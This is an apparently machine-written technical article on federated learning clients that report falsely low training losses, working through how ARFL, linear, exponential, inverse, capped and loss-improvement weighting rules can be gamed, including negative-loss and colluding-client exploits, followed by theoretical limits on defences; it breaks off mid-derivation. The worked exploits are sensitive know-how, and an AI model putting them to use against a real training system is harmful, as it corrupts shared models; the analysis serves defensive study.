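# Falsely low training losses reported by clients in federated learning

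## Federated learning and the losses that clients report

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, without collecting the data in one place. The parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends only the result to a central server, which combines the clients' results. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method and introduced its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They were thinking of phones, which hold photos and typed text that are useful for training but often too private to upload. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) puts the usual number of clients at 2 to 100 when they are organisations, and at up to ten billion when they are phones or other small devices.

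Some servers also ask each client for its training loss, which measures how badly the model does on the client's data, and give more influence to clients with low losses. The server cannot compute the loss itself because it has no access to the data. A client can therefore report a low loss that it never measured and gain influence over the shared model.

### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. The server picks the clients for the round, often at random, and sends each of them the current model's parameters $w_t$, a long list of numbers. Each client then trains on its own data in small batches. For each batch, it computes the gradient (the direction in which the error rises fastest) and moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. It may pass over the whole dataset several times before it sends its changed parameters $w_{t+1}^i$ to the server. The server takes a weighted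 average of the parameters it receives and uses the result as the model for the next round. On phones, a typical round involves 50 to 5,000 devices, and a model needs 500 to 10,000 rounds.

In McMahan and colleagues' algorithm, Federated Averaging or FedAvg, the average is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_i \frac{m_i}{M}\, w_{t+1}^i$$

where $m_i$ is the number of examples that client $i$ holds and $M$ is the total over the clients in the round. The fraction $m_i/M$ is the client's aggregation weight. Three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples get weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

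A client can also return its gradient $g_i$ and leave the step to the server. For a single step of size $\eta$ this comes to the same thing, because the weights add up to 1:

$$\sum_i \frac{m_i}{M}\,(w_t - \eta g_i) = w_t - \eta \sum_i \frac{m_i}{M}\, g_i$$

Either way, what the client returns is its update.

The weights in FedAvg do not depend on the quality of a client's data. A client with 600 mislabelled photographs gets the same weight of 0.6 as a client with 600 correctly labelled ones.

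### What the loss measures

For a model that sorts inputs into classes, the usual loss is cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. Suppose the model reads handwritten digits. If it gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9, the loss on that image is $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.61. A client that held just these three images would have an average loss of 1.80, most of it from the one bad mistake. In general, the client's training loss at a model $w$ is the average over its own examples:

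$$F_i(w) = \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i} \ell(w; x_j, y_j)$$

with $x_j$ the image, $y_j$ its label and $\ell$ the loss on that one example.

A model that guesses uniformly among ten classes gives each a probability of 0.1, so its loss is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ on every image. A digit classifier starts training near this loss and, if it learns well, ends far below it. A client whose labels are random can report an average loss above 2.3 once the model has become confident. If the model puts 0.9 on one digit and splits the rest evenly among the other nine, a random label matches that digit one time in ten, and the average loss is about 4.1.

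A high loss can come from bad data or from good data that are unusual, such as the digits of someone with odd handwriting. Client data are normally heterogeneous, or non-IID (not all drawn from one common distribution), and McMahan and colleagues allow for the possibility that one client's loss is an arbitrarily bad guide to the loss over everyone's data. A server that collects losses has to act on one of these interpretations. Some designers have chosen to treat a high loss as a sign of bad data, and others as a sign of unusual but good data.

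### Why a server asks for losses

*Auto-weighted Robust Federated Learning with Corrupted Data Sources* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2022) describes ARFL, a method that treats a high loss as a sign of corruption. It is meant for cases such as tampered sensors and careless crowd workers, whose data the server cannot inspect. The server compares each client's reported loss with the average among the clients with the lowest losses, and reduces the weight of clients well above that average, to zero if necessary. FedLAW, the method in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025), can also raise a client's weight when its loss is low, but combines this with a check on how well the clients' gradients agree.

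Work on fairness treats a high reported loss as a sign that the model is failing the client and that training should give that client more weight. The idea goes back to *Agnostic Federated Learning* (2019), which trains for the worst possible mixture of the clients' data instead of the average one. *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (Li, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2019) makes the strength of the correction adjustable. It raises each client's loss $F_i$ to the power $q+1$ before adding the losses up, which in effect multiplies the client's gradient by $F_i^q$. With $q=0$ this is ordinary FedAvg. With $q=1$, a client with a loss of 2 has four times as much influence on the update as one with a loss of 0.5 and an equally large gradient and dataset.

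Ro, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging*, trained a Spanish keyboard model on millions of users' devices, giving more weight to the regional groups on which the model did badly. Perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy, fell from 56.0 to 53.4 for Argentine Spanish, the hardest group, but rose from 44.2 to 52.2 for the Spanish of the United States. Reweighting to help one group can evidently make the model much worse for another. A cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation gave the server only the sum of the losses for each group, never any single client's loss. A rule that weights each client by its own loss cannot work from such sums alone.

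A server can also use losses to choose which clients train. In *Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2020), Cho, Wang and Joshi describe a scheme in which the server sends the current model to a pool of candidates, each candidate returns its loss, and those with the highest losses take part. They report training up to three times as fast as with random selection. Asking every candidate requires extra communication, so a server may instead use the loss from the last round in which a client took part. *Bandit-based Communication-Efficient Client Selection Strategies for Federated Learning* (2020) describes these older losses as potentially noisy and stale.

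Finally, operators want to monitor training. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's production system, in which phones return metrics along with their updates. *Oort* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) notes that real deployments often collect the training loss anyway. Reporting it takes almost no extra computation, since training already produces it, and adds one number to an update that may hold millions. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu, 2026) uses the series of reported losses to detect malicious clients. The server compares each client's loss with its previous one and, for some rounds, reduces the weight of a client whose loss jumps or stays high without changing.

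### Which way it pays to lie

The profitable lie depends on which of these uses the server makes of the number. FewFedWeight, a system for language tasks by Dong, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *FewFedWeight*, makes the weight directly proportional to the loss, so that clients with harder tasks count for more:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{L_i}{\sum_j L_j}$$

If four clients report losses of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2, the first gets a weight of 0.125. Its weight would rise to 0.59 if it reported 5 instead, and fall to 0.03 if it reported 0.1, so a client that wanted more weight would not get it by under-reporting. The same holds for the other fairness methods, including recent ones that use a different number. In *FedGA* (Liu, 2025), each client uploads the model's accuracy on its validation data, and gains weight by reporting a low accuracy.

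When selecting clients, Oort prefers those with high losses, and Lai and colleagues warn that a client may deliberately report an arbitrarily high loss. To counter this, they cap the score that a loss can earn, for example at the 95th percentile of all scores, choose participants partly at random from the high scorers, and remove a client from selection after a set number of rounds.

Ben Mansour, Duplessis and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning Aggregation*, present a rule for each direction. FedWorse gives all the weight to the client with the highest loss, measured above the best loss that client could reach, and FedBetter gives it all to the client with the lowest. They derive FedWorse from a bound on the speed of training, but justify FedBetter only by the intuition that following the quickest learner may help on an easy task. ARFL favours low losses for a firmer reason, which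 is to exclude bad data, but this also gives clients an incentive to report a low loss whatever their data look like. From here on, "loss-based weighting" means a rule that favours low losses.

### What an honest report requires

A reported loss means what the server takes it to mean only if the client computed it on its real data, with the model the server sent, followed the agreed procedure, and sent the result unchanged.

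The condition about the model is easy to break by accident. In ARFL, the client measures its loss on the model as received, before training. Training normally lowers the loss on the client's own examples, so a client that measured afterwards would report a lower loss without intending to mislead. An honestly reported loss can also go out of date, because when ARFL does not select a client in a round, the server keeps using that client's last loss, which was measured on an older model.

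The procedure specifies which loss function to use and which examples to average over. A client that averages over only its ten easiest examples has computed a real loss, but not the one the server asked for. The requested loss also differs between systems. In FewFedWeight, for example, it includes the error on labels that the shared model generated. Some designs also let clients alter the loss before sending it. Lai and colleagues let clients add random noise to protect their privacy, so a server that permits this cannot treat every small discrepancy as a lie.

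Another survey, *Federated Learning in Mobile Edge Networks* (2019), states the usual assumption in federated learning that data owners are honest, train on their real data and submit their true local models. This assumption covers the data and the update but not the reported loss, which the server needs a separate reason to believe.

The two messages can be false independently of each other. Bhaskar and colleagues study what they call loss manipulation, in which a client alters the number it reports without directly tampering with its gradients. If the update is honest, the client's gain from under-reporting is a model that leans towards its own data, which may be all it wants. The reverse also happens: a client can send a harmful update with a perfectly true loss. Or it can falsify both. One test of FedLAW has malicious clients send roughly the reverse of their gradient, and report a loss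 somewhat below the honest clients' average, but not so far below that a simple filter for outliers would catch it. The server has no data on which to check whether the loss and the update belong together. (Li, Sanjabi and colleagues' fairness method is an exception to the separation. There the client multiplies the loss into its update before sending, and the server never receives the loss as a number of its own.)

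### Types of attacker

In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a client's local data, and the client trains on the corrupted data exactly as instructed. The standard example is flipping labels. Data poisoning breaks only one of the four conditions, the one about real data, because the client still measures its loss correctly and reports it truthfully. Flipped labels usually produce a high loss, which ARFL relies on. But an attacker who can invent data could fill the dataset with examples that the model already gets right, and the client would truthfully report a very low loss.

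Model poisoning means sending an update that did not come from the prescribed training. By itself, it affects none of the four conditions, because they concern the loss. But someone who can replace the update before it leaves the client can generally replace the loss too.

A Byzantine client may send anything, so it can break all four conditions. The term comes from distributed computing, where it describes a component that can fail in any manner, including maliciously. Definitions in the literature often mention only the update. For instance, *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) describes a malicious client as one that returns an arbitrary vector. That is enough in the paper's setting, because a trusted server measures the losses itself, but the definition must also cover false losses when clients report their own.

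Under-reporting its loss is a very mild form of Byzantine behaviour for a client that otherwise follows the rules. The client only has to control one number and needs no skill in designing a harmful update. Some defences against compromised clients make even that harder. Bonawitz and colleagues use Android's remote attestation, a check that helps to ensure that only genuine devices and apps take part, and they say it gives some protection against data poisoning. They leave open what to do about people who manipulate a model using genuine phones.

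ARFL's threat model covers only data poisoning. Li, Ngai and colleagues assume that corrupted clients alter their features or labels, that they do not collude, and that the best shared model has a higher loss on their data than on clean data. A client with bad data can satisfy all of these assumptions and still keep its weight by reporting a good client's loss.

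## How a false low loss changes the weights

How much a client gains by under-reporting its loss depends on the formula that turns losses into aggregation weights, and can be calculated algebraically. In an example that works for most of the formulas, ten clients hold equal amounts of data. Nine report a loss of 2.3, about what an untrained model gives with ten classes, and the tenth reports 0 regardless of its real loss. FedAvg, which ignores losses, gives each client a weight of 0.10.

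### The weights in ARFL

ARFL, the method of Li and colleagues, chooses the model and the weights together. It looks for parameters $w$ and weights $\alpha_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \alpha_i L_i(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \frac{\alpha_i^2}{m_i}$$

where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. $L_i$ is the loss that client $i$ reports, $m_i$ is its number of examples, and $\lambda$ is a positive number that the operator sets.

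Minimizing the first sum alone would put all the weight on the client with the lowest loss. The second sum penalizes this. It is smallest when each client's weight is proportional to its amount of data, as in FedAvg. With ten clients that hold equal amounts of data, it is ten times that minimum when one client has all the weight. Li and colleagues take both sums from an upper bound on the model's error on new data. The bound includes the penalty because a loss averaged over fewer examples is a less reliable guide to that error.

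For a fixed model, the best weights have a simple form. At the minimum, moving a little weight from one client to another cannot lower the total, so $L_i + \lambda\alpha_i/m_i$ must have the same value $\nu$ for every client with a positive weight. Solving for $\alpha_i$ gives

$$\alpha_i = \frac{m_i}{\lambda}\,(\nu - L_i) \quad \text{if } L_i < \nu, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

A client's weight is therefore proportional to how far its reported loss lies below a cut-off, and a client above the cut-off has no weight. The weights must add up to 1, which fixes the cut-off at

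$$\nu = \bar{L}_p + \frac{\lambda}{M_p}$$

where $p$ is the number of clients that keep a positive weight, $M_p$ is the number of examples they hold between them, and $\bar{L}_p$ is their average loss. To find $p$, the server ranks the clients by loss and goes down the list until the next client would get nothing. This is the content of Li and colleagues' second theorem, in slightly different notation.

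In the example, let $\lambda$ equal $M$, the total number of examples. The average loss is 2.07 and the cut-off is 3.07. The liar's weight is $3.07/10 \approx 0.31$, and each honest client's is $0.77/10 \approx 0.08$. One false number has tripled the liar's weight, which is now four times an honest client's.

The penalty keeps the lying client from getting more weight. ARFL chooses the weights that minimize the objective, and here the minimum is 2.33. The objective would be 2.57 with equal weights and 5.00 if the lying client got all the weight.

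A false low loss also lowers the average, which lowers the cut-off for everybody else. Suppose that one of the nine honest clients has unusual data and a loss of 3.2. If the tenth client truthfully reports 2.3, the cut-off is 3.39 and the unusual client gets a weight of 0.02. If the tenth client reports 0 instead, the cut-off falls to 3.16, the unusual client gets no weight, and the tenth client gets a weight of 0.32.

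### What λ does

With a very large $\lambda$, the penalty outweighs the losses and ARFL becomes FedAvg. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the client with the lowest loss gets everything. In the example, the liar's weight is

$$\alpha = 0.1\left(1 + 2.07\,\frac{M}{\lambda}\right)$$

as long as the honest clients have any weight left. That makes 0.12 at $\lambda = 10M$, 0.31 at $\lambda = M$ and 0.51 at $\lambda = 0.5M$. At $\lambda = 0.23M$, the honest clients' weights reach zero and the liar has a weight of 1.

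Li and colleagues set $\lambda = 10{,}000M$ when they tested ARFL on clean data and $\lambda = M$ when some clients had corrupted data. At the larger setting, a false low loss would barely raise the client's weight (to 0.10002), but ARFL would also give almost no protection against bad data. To get that protection, the operator has to make $\lambda$ small enough for reported losses to affect the weights, which lets false losses affect them too.

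Li and colleagues admit this. Their method, they write, assumes honest communication, and clients that send "extremely small fake losses" would get high weights and dominate the training. For a single client at $\lambda = M$, that is too pessimistic. With $N$ equal clients and honest losses that are $\Delta$ above the false one, the lie multiplies the liar's weight by

$$1 + \frac{N-1}{N}\,\Delta$$

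which is never more than $1+\Delta$. One liar among 100 clients would get 3.3% of the weight instead of 1%. To take everything, it would need an operator who had set $\lambda$ at $0.023M$ or below.

The gap $\Delta$ depends on the task and on the stage of training. FEMNIST, one of Li and colleagues' datasets, consists of handwritten characters in 62 classes. An untrained model has a loss of about $\ln 62 \approx 4.1$ on this dataset, so a client reporting 0 could multiply its weight by about 5. The gap shrinks as training lowers the honest losses. Once they have fallen to 0.3 in the ten-client example, a client reporting 0 gets a weight of only 0.13 at $\lambda = M$.

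### When the false report takes effect

Before the first round, the ARFL server collects a loss from every client on the initial model. In each later round, the selected clients upload their losses and new parameters. The server averages the parameters using the weights it already has, then recomputes the weights from the new losses. A falsely low loss therefore gives the client more influence the next time the server selects that client, not in the round in which the client reports it.

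A client's last reported loss stays in use until its next turn. In the FEMNIST tests, 32 of 1,039 clients took part in each round, so a single false 0 would stay in the calculation for about 32 rounds. The lying client sends no update in those rounds, but its false loss still lowers the cut-off for the others. Honest clients that have waited a long time are at a further disadvantage because their last losses come from an earlier and usually worse model, and so look too high.

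The server also rescales the weights of the selected clients so that they add up to 1. If it selects the liar and four honest clients from the example, the liar's weight rises from 0.31 to 0.50, compared with 0.20 under FedAvg. At $\lambda = 0.23M$ or below, the liar has a weight of 1 in every round it takes part in. In the rounds without it, the selected clients' weights are all zero, so the rescaling divides by zero.

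### Linear, exponential and inverse rules

Other servers use simpler formulas. Le, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *FedNolowe*, divide each client's training loss by the sum of all the losses in the round, and let the weight fall in a straight line as this normalised loss rises:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1 - \tilde{L}_i}{N-1}, \qquad \tilde{L}_i = \frac{L_i}{\sum_j L_j}$$

A client that reports a loss of 0 gets a weight of $1/(N-1)$, which is 0.11 in the example. This is the maximum, because $1-\tilde{L}_i$ is never above 1 and these scores always add up to $N-1$. The limit is weak only when very few clients take part. The maximum weight is 1/2 with three clients and 1 with two.

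An exponential rule makes each client's weight proportional to a score, $e^{-L_i/T}$, where $T$ is a positive number that acts much like ARFL's $\lambda$. FedSoftBetter, from Ben Mansour and colleagues, uses such a rule but first subtracts the lowest loss that any model could reach on the client's data. Only the client could supply that number, so a liar could falsify it too. With $T=1$ and no subtraction, the liar has a score of 1 and each honest client has a score of $e^{-2.3} \approx 0.10$, so the liar's weight is $1/1.90 \approx 0.53$. It would be 0.92 at $T=0.5$ and 0.12 at $T=10$.

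The third formula makes the weight proportional to $1/L_i$. *FedLBW* (Kundroo, Singh and Kim, 2026) applies it to losses that the server measures on its own data, so a client cannot simply make the number up. If a server applied the formula to reported losses instead, a client reporting 0.01 would have a score of 100. The nine honest clients' scores would total 3.9, so the dishonest client's weight would be 0.96. Reporting 0.001 would raise that weight to 0.996.

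How much weight a client can gain by reporting a false low loss depends on whether its score has a ceiling and how close the honest clients' scores are to that ceiling. The inverse rule has no ceiling, so a lying client can bring its weight as close to 1 as it wants. The exponential rule has a ceiling of 1 for non-negative losses, but the honest clients' scores can be so far below it that the lying client still gets most of the weight. Under the linear rule, the honest clients' scores are close to the ceiling whenever there are many honest clients. Le and colleagues make a related comparison using derivatives. As a loss approaches 0, the effect of a small change in it grows without limit under the inverse rule but stays bounded under their rule. They were concerned with honest but very uneven losses, but the same algebra applies to false ones.

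The next table gives the tenth client's weight in three situations. In the first two, one early in training and one late, the client reports a loss of 0 (or 0.01 under the inverse rule). In the last column, it has random labels and truthfully reports a loss of 4.1.

| Rule | False report, honest losses 2.3 | False report, honest losses 0.3 | True report of 4.1, honest losses 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
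| FedAvg | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Linear | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| ARFL, λ = M | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Exponential, T = 1 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.002 |
| Inverse | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.008 |
| ARFL, λ = 0.23M | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0 |

The linear rule is hard to exploit mainly because the losses have little effect on the weights. The client with random labels keeps almost half its normal weight, and would keep 89% if there were 100 clients instead of ten. ARFL removes this client completely. Le and colleagues list the inability to suppress every high-loss client as a weakness of the linear rule.

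A client with bad data may gain more from avoiding exclusion than from extra influence. Late in training, reporting a loss of 0 raises its weight under ARFL from 0 to 0.13. Reporting 0.3 would still raise it to 0.10, and that lie would be very hard to spot because the other clients report the same loss.

Le and colleagues describe FedAsl, a rule by Talukder and colleagues that favours losses near the median instead of low ones. With the settings that Le and colleagues used, the client reporting 0 in the first situation would get a weight below 0.01. But under this rule, a client with bad data would instead report a loss near the median to get about as much weight as an honest client.

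### Negative losses

So far the lowest possible report has been 0. Cross-entropy on class labels is never negative, so a server can reject negative reports without rejecting any honest client. ARFL's published algorithm has no such check. Under ARFL with $\lambda = M$, each further drop of 1 in the tenth client's report adds 0.09 to its weight. When that report reaches $-7.7$, which is 10 below the honest clients' losses, the average report is 1.3 and the cut-off is 2.3. The honest clients' losses then equal the cut-off, so those clients get no weight and the tenth client gets all of it.

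The exponential rule would give the liar a weight of 0.9996 for the same report. The linear rule is the safest of these for non-negative losses, but a negative loss can push its weights outside the range from 0 to 1. If the liar reports a loss of $-18.4$, its weight is exactly 1. If it reports $-20.6$, the losses add up to only 0.1, and dividing by this small sum gives the liar a weight of 23 and each honest client a weight of about $-2.4$. The server would then subtract what the honest clients had learned.

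Checking for negative losses is therefore essential, and it takes little computation. But the check does not work for every loss function. The negative log of a probability density, for example, can be below zero even when a client reports it honestly, so the operator has to choose a different lower limit.

### Several liars at once

ARFL's assumption that corrupted clients do not collude offers little protection against false losses, because each one's best lie is to report a loss of 0, which requires no coordination.

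If a fraction $c$ of equal clients report 0, the others report $\Delta$, and $\lambda = M$, the liars' combined weight is

$$c\,\bigl(1 + (1-c)\,\Delta\bigr)$$

until $c\Delta$ reaches 1, at which point the honest clients have no weight left. With $\Delta = 2.3$, two liars among ten clients have 57% of the weight, three have 78%, and four have 95%. The honest clients lose everything when the liars make up 1/2.3 of the total, or 44 clients out of 100. A majority of the weight takes far fewer, only 18 out of 100. On the 62-class task, where an untrained model has a loss of about 4.1, a quarter of the clients could take all the weight at the start of training. So Li and colleagues' warning about domination, which overstates what one client can do at $\lambda = M$, is right for a moderately large group.

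Under the other rules, three liars among ten clients would get 33% (linear), 81% (exponential) or 99% (inverse).

A weight cap limits each client separately. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* includes a capped rule that uses only losses, as a baseline for comparison with FedLAW, which also uses gradients. The baseline is an adaptation of a general optimisation method called BSUM (block successive upper-bound minimisation). In each round, the server makes a provisional update of the model, asks the clients for their losses on it, and then solves

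$$\min_{\alpha} \sum_i \alpha_i L_i \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1, \quad 0 \le \alpha_i \le t$$

where at most $s$ of the weights may be above zero. This is a linear program apart from the limit on the number of weights, and the solution is easy to describe. The server starts with the lowest loss and gives each client the maximum weight $t$ until it has handed out the whole of 1. It then redoes the model update with the new weights, so a false loss takes effect in the same round.

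If the operator expects $b$ malicious clients among $n$, the natural settings are $s = n-b$ and $t = 1/(n-b)$, which give equal weight to the $n-b$ clients with the lowest reported losses and zero weight to the rest. With 200 clients, 80 of them malicious, the server gives 120 clients a weight of 1/120 each. If the malicious clients truthfully reported higher losses than everyone else, the server would exclude exactly those 80. If they instead report the lowest losses, they get 80/120, or 67%, of the total weight. The server then includes only 40 of the 120 honest clients and excludes the 80 with the highest losses, which may well be high because those clients have unusual data.

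Under BSUM, a single liar gains little, since its weight can rise only from 0.5% under equal weights to 0.83%. But a group of $b$ liars can get $b/(n-b)$ of the total weight, which is more than half once they are over a third of the clients and all of it once they are half. Only the ranking of the losses counts, so a false loss just below the lowest honest one works as well as 0. In ARFL, a larger gap brings more weight, which gives liars a reason to report extreme numbers that a server might notice.

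### Rules that reward a falling loss

Some servers look at how much a client's loss has improved since the previous round. Mächler, Ezhov and colleagues (2021), in *FedCostWAvg*, proposed such a rule for the Federated Tumor Segmentation Challenge, known as FeTS, in which competitors design ways of combining models that different hospitals have trained to outline brain tumours on scans. The idea is that an update that barely improved the local loss should count for less. The rule won the 2021 challenge. A client's weight is

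$$\alpha_i = \gamma\,\frac{m_i}{M} + (1-\gamma)\,\frac{k_i}{\sum_j k_j}, \qquad k_i = \frac{\text{previous loss of client } i}{\text{current loss of client } i}$$

and $\gamma = 0.5$ worked best in their experiments, although they did not have the computing power for a thorough search.

According to *The MICCAI Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) Challenge 2024* (2025), each hospital validates the model it receives on its own data, trains it, and returns the validation results with its update. *Robust Learning Protocol for Federated Tumor Segmentation Challenge* (2022) describes the same kind of weighting with validation losses instead of training losses. A dishonest hospital can misreport either loss, because the training and validation data are both on its own machines.

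Suppose all ten clients had a loss of 2.5 in the previous round. Nine now report 2.3 and each have a ratio of 1.09. The tenth reports 0.01, which gives it a ratio of 250 and 96% of the half of the formula that depends on losses. Its total weight is 0.53. Because the other half depends only on data size, a single client in this example cannot get more than 0.55, however low a loss it reports.

Under this rule, a client gains no extra weight by repeating the same false loss. If it reports 0.01 again in the next round, its ratio is 1, and it has slightly less weight than an honest client that is still improving. To keep its advantage, it has to keep reporting smaller losses or occasionally raise its reported loss so that it can fall again. A client that alternated between 0.01 and an over-report of 100 would have a weight of about 0.55 in one round and 0.05 in the next, or 0.30 on average.

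FedPIDAvg, which won in 2022, uses the difference between the two losses instead of the ratio. *FedPID* (Mächler, Grimberg and colleagues, 2024) gives its weights as 45% data size, 45% share of the total fall in loss, and 10% share of the losses summed over recent rounds. As published, the formula has no protection against a negative or very small total fall. Suppose nine clients' losses each fall by 0.2 while the tenth falsely reports a rise of 2. The total fall is $1.8 - 2 = -0.2$. The tenth client's share is $-2/{-0.2} = 10$, and each honest client's is $-1$. Multiplied by 0.45, this term adds 4.5 to the tenth client's weight and subtracts 0.45 from each of the others. A negative or very small total could also occur without any lying, late in training, when small rises and falls in honest losses nearly cancel.

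In the 2024 version, FedPID, the last term is a client's loss in the second round divided by its current loss. A client could exaggerate its loss in the second round, report truthfully afterward, and still get extra weight from this term in every later round.

### What the extra weight does to the model

Let $u$ be the average change that the honest clients make to the parameters in a round, $v$ the change the liar sends, and $a$ the liar's weight. If the honest clients share the rest of the weight equally, the model changes by

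$$(1-a)\,u + a\,v$$

If the liar trains honestly and falsifies only its loss, the model shifts towards fitting the liar's data. In a simple example, the model has one parameter, the honest clients' loss is lowest at 0, the liar's is lowest at 1, and both rise with the square of the distance from their minimum. With fixed weights, training settles at the liar's weight $a$, which is 0.10 under FedAvg, 0.31 under ARFL with $\lambda = M$, and 0.96 under the inverse rule with a report of 0.01. The honest clients' extra loss grows with $a^2$, so it is more than nine times as large under ARFL as under FedAvg. In a real system, the weights would change during training. As the model moved away from the honest clients' minimum, their losses would rise further above the liar's reported 0, and ARFL would give the liar still more weight.

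A client that reports a falsely low loss does less harm if its data resemble the other clients' data, but the model still loses some of the benefit of averaging over many clients. One measure of this is the effective number of clients, $1/\sum_i \alpha_i^2$, which falls from 10 under FedAvg to 6.8 under ARFL with $\lambda = M$, and to 1.1 under the inverse rule. Li and colleagues saw the harm of relying on one client even with truthful losses, when a very small $\lambda$ made the model fit a single client's data.

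To save effort, a client may skip training and return the model unchanged, so that $v = 0$. The model then moves at $1-a$ times the honest speed, which is 90% under FedAvg, 69% under ARFL, 47% under the exponential rule and 4% under the inverse rule. Training under the inverse rule would take roughly 27 times as many rounds as without the liar, and if the liar's weight were 1, the model would stop moving.

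A false low loss does the most damage when the client also sends a harmful update, such as the honest change with its sign reversed. With $v = -u$, the model moves at $1-2a$ times the honest speed. This is 80% of the honest speed under FedAvg and 39% under ARFL. The model moves backwards at 5% of the honest speed under the exponential rule and at 92% under the inverse rule.

An attacker that can send an update of any size can cancel all progress without reporting a false loss. With a weight of 0.10, it can do this by reversing the honest change and multiplying it by 9. With a weight of 0.31, multiplying by 2.3 is enough. But many servers clip updates, meaning they shorten any update above a certain length, and then the attacker can do more damage only by getting more weight. Suppose 80 of 200 clients send reversed updates of normal size. With equal weights, the model would still move forward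 at 20% of the speed it would have if all clients were honest. If the same 80 clients also reported the lowest losses to a server using BSUM, the model would move backwards at 33% of that speed.

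## What theory can guarantee when losses may be false

A better weighting formula cannot by itself stop clients from gaining influence with false losses. If the server sees only the clients' messages, a lying client can send the same messages as an honest one.

### Why the server cannot tell them apart

Suppose nine of ten clients report a loss of 0.3 and the tenth reports 0.1. The tenth client may be honest and have easy data, such as digits in an unusual but very regular handwriting. Or it may have invented such digits and computed its loss and update from them. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so any rule must give the client the same weight. If that weight is high, the model may be learning from invented data, and if it is low, the model may be missing real data. More rounds do not help, because the server sends the client every new model and the client can keep computing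 its replies from the invented digits.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) makes the same point about updates. The server cannot distinguish an attacker's unusual update from one sent by a client with rare and valuable data. The paper derives a lower bound on the error from this, which holds no matter how many gradients the server collects or how long it trains.

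A small example shows where such a bound comes from. A model has one parameter, each client's data is a single number, and the client's loss is the squared distance between that number and the parameter. Eight clients send messages that fit data at 0, and two send messages that fit data at 1. The server knows that at most two of the ten are malicious. If the two clients at 1 are malicious, the best model for the honest clients is 0. If two of the clients at 0 are malicious instead, the honest clients are six at 0 and two at 1, so their best model is 0.25. Any value the server picks is at least 0.125 away from the best model in one of the two cases.

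Asking for losses does not help the server here, because in both cases every client reports exactly the loss that its supposed data would give, and that loss agrees perfectly with the gradient. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (2024) proves a lower bound using a one-parameter example of this kind, with two possible sets of honest clients. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) constructs a more general version, in which two training problems have different solutions but a robust method of combining updates gives the same result on both.

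### What each way out assumes

Any guarantee requires a majority of clients to be honest. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) proves this with an example in which half the clients have data that fit a parameter of −1, the other half have data that fit 1, and either half may be malicious. A method that always came within 0.5 of the honest clients' optimum would have to come within 0.5 of both −1 and 1, which is impossible. But an honest majority is not enough. In the earlier example, the server could not find the right answer even though eight of the ten clients were honest.

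The server also has to assume that honest clients are similar. If the two unusual clients had data at 10 instead of 1, the unavoidable error would be 1.25 instead of 0.125. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) concludes that no meaningful guarantee is possible without a limit on how much honest clients differ. Most work in this area limits how much their gradients differ, but a server that uses losses also needs a limit on how much their losses differ. If it assumes that honest losses lie between 0.28 and 0.32, it can reject a report of 0. But it would also reject an honest client with unusually easy data, and a client with bad data could still report 0.3.

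A server that holds its own data can measure loss itself instead of relying on the client's report. Those data must be clean and resemble the clients' data. Otherwise, an honest client with unusual data will score badly on the server's test.

A client could also prove that it computed the loss with the prescribed program. This rules out a made-up loss, but the server still has to assume that the data are genuine. Every client in the example with data at 0 and 1 could give such a proof.

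### How FedLAW sets the weights

FedLAW, which Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues present in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, relies on an honest majority and on similarity between honest clients. They designed it for a moderate number of long-lived clients, such as hospitals or banks, that all take part in every round. In their notation, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $w_i$ for the aggregation weight of client $i$, and $f_i$ for its loss. The server looks for the model and the weights together:

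$$\min_{w}\;\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i f_i(\theta)$$

The constraints are the same as in BSUM, the capped rule that uses only losses. Each weight is at most $t$, and at most $s$ weights are above zero. If the operator expects up to $b$ malicious clients, $s = n-b$. If the operator has no estimate of $b$, Parsa and colleagues suggest starting with $s = n$ and reducing it gradually.

Finding the best model for every possible set of weights would take far too long, so FedLAW replaces the inner minimization with one gradient step. If $G$ is a table with one client's gradient in each column, the step leads to $\theta - \alpha G w$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. The server then wants the weights that minimize

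$$\Phi(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i f_i(\theta - \alpha G w)$$

The weights appear both outside the loss, where they determine whose loss counts, and inside it, where they determine where the model moves. A group of clients does well if its members have low losses after the model takes a step in the direction they jointly propose. BSUM holds the inner weights fixed, so it leaves out their effect on where the model moves.

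Each round takes two exchanges. In the first, the server sends the model and the clients return their gradients $G$. The server makes a provisional model with the current weights and sends it out. In the second exchange, the clients return their losses $\tilde f$ and gradients $\tilde G$ at the provisional model. The server then computes a score for every client:

$$h = w + \alpha\beta\, G^{\mathsf T}\tilde G\, w - \beta \tilde f$$

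This is one gradient step on $\Phi$, and $\beta$ is its size. For client $j$, the formula comes to

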